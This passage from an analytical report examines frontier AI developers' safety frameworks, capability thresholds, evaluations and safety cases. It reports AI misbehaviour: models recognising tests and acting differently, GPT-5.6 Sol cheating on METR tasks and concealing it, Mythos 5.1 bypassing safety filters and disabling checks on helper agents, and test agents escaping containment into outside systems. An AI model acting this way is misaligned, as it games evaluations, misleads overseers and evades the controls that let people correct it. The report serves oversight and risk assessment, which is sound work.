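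A developer also has to decide what to do when it isn't sure whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI began adding precautions before confirming this. Anthropic took the opposite default on a different threshold, for automated AI research, in its November system card (a report published with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not consider the threshold met but called the assessment uncertain. In February, however, Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 because it could less easily rule out that the model had crossed a threshold, although it had not concluded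 that the model had done so.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" alongside its critical ones in some areas (Google DeepMind, 2025). A lower level gives staff time to prepare, provided that the framework also sets out what to do when a model reaches it.

### Which safeguards a threshold triggers

The table follows the imagined model through each framework, assuming that the known weapon could kill thousands of people.

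| Framework | Threshold reached | What the developer must do | Wording that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The lower of two | Keep protections at least as strong as its current set, which includes filters, access controls and security against theft | "basic technical backgrounds" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High | Have sufficient safeguards before release; only Critical also requires them during development | "known" threats |
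| Google DeepMind, September 2025 wording | Its critical level, if expected harm rises enough | Have an internal body approve a safety case before general release | "additional expected harm" |
| Meta, version 1.1 (since replaced) | High or critical | At high, no release until the risk is lower; at critical, stop development if it cannot reduce the risk | "uniquely enable" |

Under three of the frameworks, the developer could release the model with safeguards. Under Meta's earlier framework, Meta might have had to stop developing the same model, but only if no other model or tool offered the same help. If a rival carelessly released a model that did, Meta's model could have left the critical category without becoming any less capable.

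Safeguards may differ in strength even where the consequence is the same on paper. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that OpenAI's text generally did not say how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked. Repeated attempts can get past even a filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that their safeguards are hard to get round "reliably, sustainably". This standard is closer to what matters, but it still doesn't include a number.

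Adding a second condition to a threshold can postpone the safeguards. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said that the model also had to be able to work independently for long periods before the safeguards applied. Fortune (2026) noted that the models behind the July attack on Hugging Face had reportedly operated on their own for days, which would seem to meet that condition. If a safeguard depends on two abilities, a developer has to test for both, and outsiders need to know how the developer measures each.

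### Who decides

At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The Trust helps choose the company's directors, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company, so people with less to gain review the most self-serving argument.

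At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to management, and a board committee oversees the process. *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in late July and divided its work among other teams. This could bring the assessors closer to the engineers who build the safeguards, but it leaves no separate team whose main job is to look for the worst cases.

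In its independent analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Frontier Risk welcomed the new tracked levels but called the governance section thin and found that the framework still relied on internal judgement. At all four companies, people inside the firm make the final decision. British oil companies, by comparison, could not operate a platform until the Health and Safety Executive had accepted their safety case.

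### Studies that compare and score frameworks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All twelve have provisions on accountability and on updating the policy, but only eight contain conditions for halting development. Nine cover how often to test, and seven cover how to draw out a model's full abilities.

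Such a count shows whether an element is present, not how strong it is. A promise to stop whenever safeguards are inadequate counts the same as a promise to stop only when the company is far ahead of its rivals, so a developer could replace the first with the second without lowering its count.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and hardly any company set a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so almost half the possible points were for things that no company did. Either the whole AI industry lags behind older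 industries in managing risk, or some of the criteria do not suit AI.

For its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked a panel of experts to grade eight companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five, including Meta, a D or D−. Because the overall grades cover all six areas, the grades for safety frameworks are a better basis for comparing frameworks. The Institute campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development, and may have chosen stricter standards than a trade body would.

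*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, compares the frameworks with international risk management standards. Under ISO 31000, one of these standards, organisations should set their criteria for acceptable risk at the start of an assessment and keep reviewing them. The standard does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so a developer could follow it and still choose a very lenient threshold.

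A framework's overall score also depends on how its components are weighted. Suppose one framework scores 20 for identifying risks, 50 for analysing them, 40 for treating them and 30 for governance, while another scores 50, 20, 20 and 40. With equal weights, the first averages 35 and the second 32.5. If identification and governance count double, the first averages 31.7 and the second 36.7. A ranking is more convincing if it stays the same under reasonable changes to the weights.

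The percentage of criteria on which raters agree may also overstate how consistent their judgments are. If two raters each find that a framework meets about 20% of 65 criteria, they would agree on 68% of them by chance (0.2² + 0.8²). Agreement on 52 criteria, or 80%, closes only 37.5% of the gap between chance and perfect agreement, or (80 − 68)/(100 − 68). This share is called Cohen's kappa, and a scoring study should report it or a similar measure.

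The most basic limit of these studies is that they mostly grade documents. The two companies that the Institute graded highest overall were also the two whose models broke into outside organisations during tests in 2026. This does not prove that the grades were wrong, since both companies run many tests and disclosed what happened, but a good grade is not a forecast of safe behaviour. The scores may still do some good, because a published ranking rewards developers for making specific promises, which the law makes risky.

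### How Anthropic rewrote its limits

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Some of the changes made it stricter, some looser:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Interval between full tests extended from three months to six | Three months led to rushed tests | Looser |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by many users was the main danger | Looser |
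| February 2026 | No promise to meet the recommended safety level regardless of rivals; new Risk Reports | One company cannot control the total risk | Looser on limits, stricter on disclosure |
| April 2026 | The Trust may demand an outside review | Formalises the Trust's role | Stricter |
| July 2026 | Threshold for automated research excludes a steady pace of progress | Steady progress does not imply acceleration | Looser |

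Some of Anthropic's changes to its framework came at convenient times. It lengthened the interval between tests after running them three days late in 2024. In May 2025, it narrowed its security standard eight days before first applying it to a model. Its reasons may have been good, but they would have been easier to believe if it had made the changes a year earlier.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, made the largest changes. The May 2025 version had allowed the company to deploy or store a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or had the required safeguards. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company expects to meet its own recommendation for known biological weapons, but says it cannot by itself guarantee a level of safety for the most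 advanced systems.

Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The policy's main argument is that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do research on the strongest models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

Whether a pause by one developer would reduce the total risk depends on how much its rivals' risk would rise in response. Suppose four developers each add 1 percentage point to the annual risk of a catastrophe, and a fifth, more careful one adds 0.5. If the fifth pauses and the others' risk stays the same, the total falls from 4.5% to 4%. If its customers and staff move to the others and raise their combined risk by more than 0.5 points, the pause increases the total. Nobody has measured this effect. Every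 developer that considers itself safer than its rivals could also use this argument against pausing, and they could all do so at once.

Anthropic kept some commitments to delay. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all rivals that have or will soon have such a model also have strong safety measures, it will match those measures or delay. Neither commitment covers what seems to be the most likely case, a close race in which some rivals are careless or secretive. For cases outside these two commitments, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

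A threshold can change in meaning while covering the same subject. In March 2025, Anthropic added a level for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. The July 2026 threshold for new weapons requires a model to stand in for a scarce specialist. A model that halved the time such a programme needed, but left it dependent on the specialist, could reach the March 2025 threshold but not the July 2026 one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the thresholds since the previous report.

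### A threshold that Anthropic said it had met

Whether AI meets the threshold for automated AI research can depend heavily on how the threshold is defined. One way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and better algorithms each contribute a threefold gain in a normal year, or ninefold combined. At double the pace, two years of progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the work does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

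The July revision excluded another case. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI, and AI tools bring it back up to ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace, because two years of threefold progress (3 × 3 = 9) now take one year. Anthropic would not count this as meeting the threshold, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, and that this has proved hard to define.

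On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, it based this on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The announcement came four months after the company changed the definition in July, which is evidence against the suspicion that it made the change to avoid ever declaring the threshold met. But a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose this, and investors may not regard faster research as bad news.

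The practical consequences are less clear. At this threshold, Anthropic plans measures that include logging all critical development work and having AI search the logs for problems. But the policy requires an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a Risk Report covers a model that has itself crossed the threshold and the report's public version omits important information. Read literally, the second condition is not yet met if the company has reached the threshold through expected progress but no model has crossed it. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic was considering another update to keep humans in control of developing frontier models.

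### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, and that most of the document dated from 2023. OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader tightening, not just a reaction to the attack on Hugging Face.

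Meanwhile, OpenAI applied the old text. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, designated Astra as the first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and kept many experiments on hold until they met a stricter security standard. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. These are real burdens, so the assessment had substance, although the attack and the public attention would probably have led to some of the same measures.

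OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) argues that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration and says that a framework to codify the practice is still being prepared. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI does not seem to have released a new version of its Preparedness Framework in the meantime.

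### Can a limit bind the firm that sets it?

The argument for revising thresholds is that the early ones were guesses. In 2023, nobody knew which tests would be informative or which abilities would arrive first. Anthropic explains that it set its original threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own partly to have some threshold while it learned more. It later concluded that this ability did not call for stronger safeguards. Keeping a bad threshold would waste effort on a minor danger and perhaps leave less for a major one. Developers would also be slower to publish thresholds if they could never correct them.

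One criticism of letting developers revise their thresholds is that they learn how a threshold will affect their business at the same time as they learn whether it was sensible. A company with a finished model, impatient customers and a rival about to release will find reasons why the old limit was too strict, and may sincerely believe them. This is why a firm should set its risk appetite before it sees the evaluation scores, and why a bank needs its supervisor's approval before making a major change to an approved risk model.

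Both arguments are right about some revisions, so each revision needs to be judged individually. A revision made long before any model comes near the threshold deserves more trust than one made a week before a release. So does one that tightens some limits while loosening others. Outsiders can check both points if the company publishes a list of changes, as Anthropic does, but they cannot tell from the list whether the company would have made the same change if keeping the old limit had no downside for it.

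As with platforms that change how they rate risks, a developer could answer part of that doubt by applying the old and new thresholds to the same models. OpenAI could do this with Astra when it publishes its new framework. If Astra's rating dropped from Critical to High, readers could then ask OpenAI to justify the change.

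## Supporting a frontier AI risk claim with evidence

Applying old and new thresholds to the same model would show what a change of wording did, but each rating would still depend on the tests behind it. A test produces a score, such as the share of virology questions a model answers correctly. The developer then has to argue from that score to a claim such as "the risk that this model helps someone make a biological weapon is acceptable". The argument has up to four steps:

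| Step | Evidence it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The task stands for the danger | Trials in which people attempt a safe version of the real activity, with and without the model | The model passes a written test, but its users still fail in the laboratory |
| The test drew out the model's full ability | Repeated attempts, good tools, and a version of the model that does not refuse | The model refuses, runs out of time, or recognises the test and behaves differently |
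| The threshold matches real harm | An account of how the harm would happen and what prevents it now | Serious harm begins below the threshold |
| The safeguards hold | Attempts by skilled people to get past them, and monitoring after release | Attackers use a method the testers did not try |

If a model cannot do the dangerous thing, the developer can rely on the first three steps. A reader who is 90% sure of each step, and whose doubts are independent, should be about 73% sure of the conclusion (0.9³). If the model can do it, the claim depends on the safeguards.

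Mistakes in the second step nearly always make a model look weaker than it is. A high score shows that the model can do the task, but a model with a low score might still succeed on another attempt or with different tools. Reassuring claims mostly depend on low scores, so they need more supporting evidence than alarming ones.

Developers may also be tempted to discount a test only when the result is alarming. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test that simulated a covert influence campaign. A version of the model trained without the usual refusals scored within the range Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and the targets were simulated people. These objections are fair, but using simulated targets would have made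 a score below the range just as questionable.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that refuses dangerous requests will do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, so developers often test a "helpful-only" version. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version for many of its biological tests of Mythos 5.1, and that version still occasionally refused or underperformed. Anthropic believes this made no significant difference. Publishing the refusal rate would let readers check. For example, if a model scored 40% and refused 5% of the tasks, refusals could have lowered its score by at most 5 percentage points.

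Models that recognise a test are harder to correct for. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could tell tests from real use without saying so. Reading a model's written reasoning is therefore not enough to establish whether it recognised a test. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

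Suppose a model breaks its rules on 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. Testers will see it break the rules 1% of the time. If the next model breaks its rules just as often on real tasks but recognises 96% of tests, they will see a rate of 0.2%, an apparent improvement of 80%.

Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that, in an evaluation of attempts to cross containment boundaries, Opus 5.5 tried to get round its limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. This may well be a genuine improvement, but the percentage alone cannot rule out that Opus 5.5 was better at recognising the test.

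METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways. This partly reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

Monitoring a model's real work avoids part of the problem, because the model has no test to recognise. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, or launching helper agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. That figure depends on what the monitoring can catch. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was unusually good at controlling its written reasoning and completing side tasks unnoticed, and considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder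 to monitor.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's main measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depends on how METR scores these attempts:

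| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the first figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

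An example shows how scoring can have such a large effect. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (three out of six) if testers discard those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the success rate falls by 10 percentage points each time task length doubles, the difference between 30% and 70% changes the horizon by four doublings, or a factor of 16.

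How to score attempts in which the model cheated depends on the question. An employer who wants to know how much work the model can finish honestly should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about hacking should pay more attention to the cheating itself, since finding hidden code is a useful skill for an attacker. Excluding these attempts can skew the results, because models do not cheat at random. In this case, it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

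METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this judgement on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The judgement may be sensible, but it would be wrong to cite 11.3 hours as its basis.

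The problem will probably persist. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Opus 5.5 and biological weapons

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower of its two chemical and biological weapons thresholds, CB-1, which covers help with known weapons, but not CB-2, which covers help with new ones.

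Anthropic needs little evidence about the model's ability for the CB-1 finding, because it assumes the worse case. Its claim that the risk is acceptable therefore depends on the safeguards. Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier public models. Anthropic also rewards people who report ways past its filters. For Mythos 5.1, it considers the remaining catastrophic risk low but not negligible. If testers fail to get past such filters, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the success rate only for attacks like the ones they tried.

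Anthropic argues that Opus 5.5 is below the CB-2 threshold by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and still had several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. The argument therefore relies mostly on evidence in the Mythos 5.1 card, published three weeks earlier.

Experts in biology and chemistry used Mythos 5.1 to develop attack scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means help comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. Reviewers reported calculations wrong by a factor of ten or more, figures that turned out to be guesses, and very few new ideas. The model also made over-optimistic plans and corrected them only when users challenged it, so users who didn't know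 enough to object carried the errors forward.

Another exercise gave a less reassuring result. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the rest were generalists. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. This is evidence of the ability that CB-2 describes, because the threshold concerns models that can stand in for scarce specialists. The evidence is limited because five teams are too few to detect a moderate difference and nobody had to carry out a plan.

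The automated tests add less evidence than one might expect from how many there are. Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's 0.80 mark on two long virology tasks, scoring 0.81 and 0.87, but both tasks concern known pathogens. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts average 0.22. Anthropic had recently updated this test. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 against 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 against 0.59). Anthropic does not consider these small differences meaningful, but the change in order shows that such a test cannot rank models of similar ability. Anthropic also plans to drop a third test, on evading the checks of companies that sell DNA, because it increasingly doubts that the results indicate whether a design would work.

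The CB-2 finding passes the test of evidence set out at the start, because the experts could have given higher ratings and the model could have made fewer mistakes. But it depends on the judgement of a few people. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, also notes this dependence on human-run evaluations. Anthropic says it is somewhat uncertain about the judgement. When it released Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic called the same finding "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so a model below CB-2 can still do serious harm.

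Outsiders can check whether Anthropic's conclusions follow from the published scores and scales, and can test the public model with its safeguards on. They cannot repeat the tests on the helpful-only version or read the experts' attack plans, which Anthropic has good reason to withhold. They can more easily examine the argument by comparison, in which the experts compared Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 and Anthropic then compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. Successive modest improvements can add up to a large one, so Anthropic should occasionally repeat the full set of human tests and compare the results directly with the threshold.

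### A laboratory trial with novices

The first step of the chain, from the task to the danger, is the hardest to test, because researchers cannot let volunteers build a weapon. Hong and colleagues (2026) came closer than most to testing it. In a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, they asked 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus. One group could use AI models of the time, and the other had only the internet.

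In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, such as growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

The trial rules out a very large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to about 6 points better, so AI did not enable as many as a fifth of the novices to finish. But it might have nearly doubled their success rate, from 6.6% to almost 13%. A trial of this size has only about a one in four chance of detecting an increase from 6% to 12%. For an 80% chance, the researchers would have needed about 700 people.

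A developer could cite this trial as evidence that high scores on written tests exaggerated how much mid-2025 models helped novices in practice. The trial is much weaker evidence about models released a year later, and no comparable trial of those models seems to have appeared. It also has little bearing on CB-2, which concerns well-resourced teams rather than novices.

### A twofold speed-up

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research concerns a doubling of the pace of progress. In the Opus 5.5 card, the company wrote that its "internal measures do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". The same month, it reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February.

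The two statements are compatible. If the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times (1/0.74). The actual figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with the other 74%, or lower, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. Anthropic's own models also produced the ratings behind the index, so any tendency of those models to overrate Claude's role would inflate the index.

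Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's most capable internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because they came from quick, informal polls and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

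METR had much better data for its own estimate. From August to October 2026, it examined Anthropic's records on training and computing power, saw results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It found that the company's benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range for the acceleration was 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI.

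Comparing this with the threshold requires removing the part that AI did not cause. The increase in speed is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Applying the same share to the ends of the confidence interval gives 1.4 and 2.4. This range includes the threshold, and the 80% is also very uncertain. It may therefore be true that Anthropic's measures "do not show" a doubling, but they are too uncertain to rule one out.

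Two choices of data also affect the estimate. The first is whether to include unreleased models. METR includes them, so its figure is higher than the speed-up of 1.7 in Anthropic's card for another model, Haiku 5.5. A company that judges its pace only by its released models will learn late that it is accelerating. The second choice is the baseline. METR warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would raise the estimate. If the index rose by 10 points a year then and rises by 19 now, the ratio is 1.9, but if a normal rate is 12 points, the ratio is about 1.6. The index also covers tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI may improve fastest.

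Anthropic adds in the card that external testing was consistent with its finding. For that testing, METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and used five tasks to assess its effect on AI research. METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. The work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold, so it adds some evidence about the model's ability but cannot settle whether Anthropic had reached its threshold.

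With more access, METR was less sure that Anthropic was below the early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the company had crossed it by November. Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors it had crossed the threshold.

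The company's other argument, that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing its researchers, depends more on judgement. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz complains that models now score too highly on autonomy tests for the tests to be useful, leaving Anthropic to go on "vibes". Asking experienced researchers what a model still gets wrong is better than relying on vibes if they give examples, but readers outside the company cannot easily tell whether the examples are typical.

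They cannot check METR's estimate either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that it makes METR's work harder to check, but says that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the methods, but a less convincing one for withholding simple totals, such as how many unreleased models went into the estimate and how much each changed it.

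### Risk ratings before and after the escapes

Small events can test a catastrophic risk rating if they contradict one of its assumptions. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging human interests on its own initiative was "very low but not negligible". In July, it rated the alignment risk of Opus 5 (the risk of catastrophic harm from a model acting against its developers' intentions) as "very low".

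Disclosures that summer revealed that agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic then raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures. Its own incidents dated back to April, so evidence against the July rating already existed when the company published it, whether or not the people who wrote it knew.

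The incidents did not refute the rating, because none of them was a catastrophe. They happened in cybersecurity tests, where the agents' job was to attack something, so they are limited evidence of how models behave in ordinary work. They are much stronger evidence about containment. After them, it was no longer enough to argue that a dangerous model would do little harm because it could not leave its test environment.

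A reader can estimate how far to change a belief after such an event. Suppose she thought there was a 10% chance that a company's containment was poor, and that the chance of an escape in a given year was 2% with good containment and 40% with poor containment. After an escape, the chance that containment is poor is 0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02), or about 69%. Her estimate of the risk from escaping agents should rise a good deal, unless the company has since fixed the fault and tested the repair.

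Readers cannot judge whether Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" was enough, because neither term has a number attached. The change would be very large if "very low" meant under 1 in 10,000 a year and "low" meant under 1 in 100, but small if the limits were 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500.

### Reporting standards

Readers could judge more of these claims if developers reported their tests in the same way. STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, lists what a developer should disclose about automated tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. Its six groups of criteria cover how the test relates to a threat, how testers built and scored it, how they drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, how people or other baselines performed, and how the developer interpreted the results.

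The Mythos 5.1 card covers much of this. Anthropic names the threat each automated test concerns, gives the scores it would consider notable, and compares the model with human experts. It also explains why it distrusts one of the tests. Under the third group, it would be useful to add the helpful-only version's refusal rate.

STREAM concerns reporting, so a bad test can satisfy it if the developer describes the test fully. It does not make results from different tests comparable, but it would help readers see why two scores differ, for example because one developer allowed ten attempts and another allowed one. Its focus on automated tests is a larger limitation, because Anthropic's CB-2 finding depends mainly on exercises with people. For those exercises, readers would need to know how the developer chose participants, how many dropped out, and whether graders knew who had used the model.

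A developer should also state beforehand which result would change its conclusion. Anthropic did this for its long virology tasks by setting a threshold of 0.80. It could do the same for the expert ratings, for instance by promising to treat CB-2 as reached if two experts gave a 4.

### Safety cases for AI

Even complete test reports leave the reader to work out how the results support the claim about risk. A safety case would require the developer to explain that connection in writing. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues distinguish four arguments a developer could make. The first three are that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, and that the model would behave well even though it could do harm. The fourth relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved trustworthy. Anthropic argues from inability for CB-2 and relies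 on controls for CB-1.

Part of Anthropic's August Risk Report already resembles a safety case. It argues that the risk from misaligned models is low through eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims. One claim is that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Another is that measures such as monitoring would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. This structure lets a critic see which claim to attack, and the July escapes would bear most directly on the claims about containment and monitoring.

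However, each phrase could stand for a wide range of probabilities. If "very unlikely" means a 3% chance that the model is misaligned, and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the measures would stop it, the chance of a misaligned model that the measures would not stop is 0.03 × 0.4 = 1.2%. With 0.5% and 75%, it is about 0.13%, roughly a tenth as much. Giving numbers would let readers see whether they disagreed with Anthropic about the facts or about the meaning of a phrase, though it would not make the judgements more accurate.

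OpenAI's September proposal applies the idea to training runs, where the company's own containment has failed before. A safety document for such a run might claim that its agents cannot reach outside systems. The evidence could include a separate team's attempts to break out and records of all network traffic. One assumption would be that nobody changes the network settings during the run. The training team should also have to explain why the faults behind earlier escapes could not recur.

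During a training run, the system becomes more capable while the safety case is in force, a problem that mostly does not arise with an oil platform. Tests from the first week may be poor evidence about the model in the sixth. The safety case therefore needs an expiry condition, such as a set rise in the model's score on hacking tasks. When that condition is met, the developer pauses the run and repeats the attempts to break out.

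## Choosing and paying an independent reviewer

Outsiders usually can't check a safety case for a training run because the company holds the records. They have to rely on a reviewer who has seen those records, and "independently reviewed" can describe three quite different jobs.

Three kinds of review could give different results for the payment firm that got a residual score of 1.4 by treating its controls as 60% effective. A reviewer who checks only whether the firm followed its own method will repeat the calculation and confirm the 1.4. A reviewer who checks whether the method is sound will ask where the 60% came from. If the firm merely counted items on a checklist, this reviewer will conclude that the rating has no support, but won't know what it should be. A reviewer who redoes the assessment might plant suspicious transactions and find that the controls catch 30% of them. The firm's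 inherent score is 3.5, so its residual score would then be 3.5 × 0.7 = 2.45, which is medium.

A reviewer assessing a firm's method can reject its argument and still accept its conclusion. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The case relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, and agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. By contrast, for its November study of how fast Anthropic was progressing, METR made its own estimate from the company's data.

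### Reasonable and limited assurance

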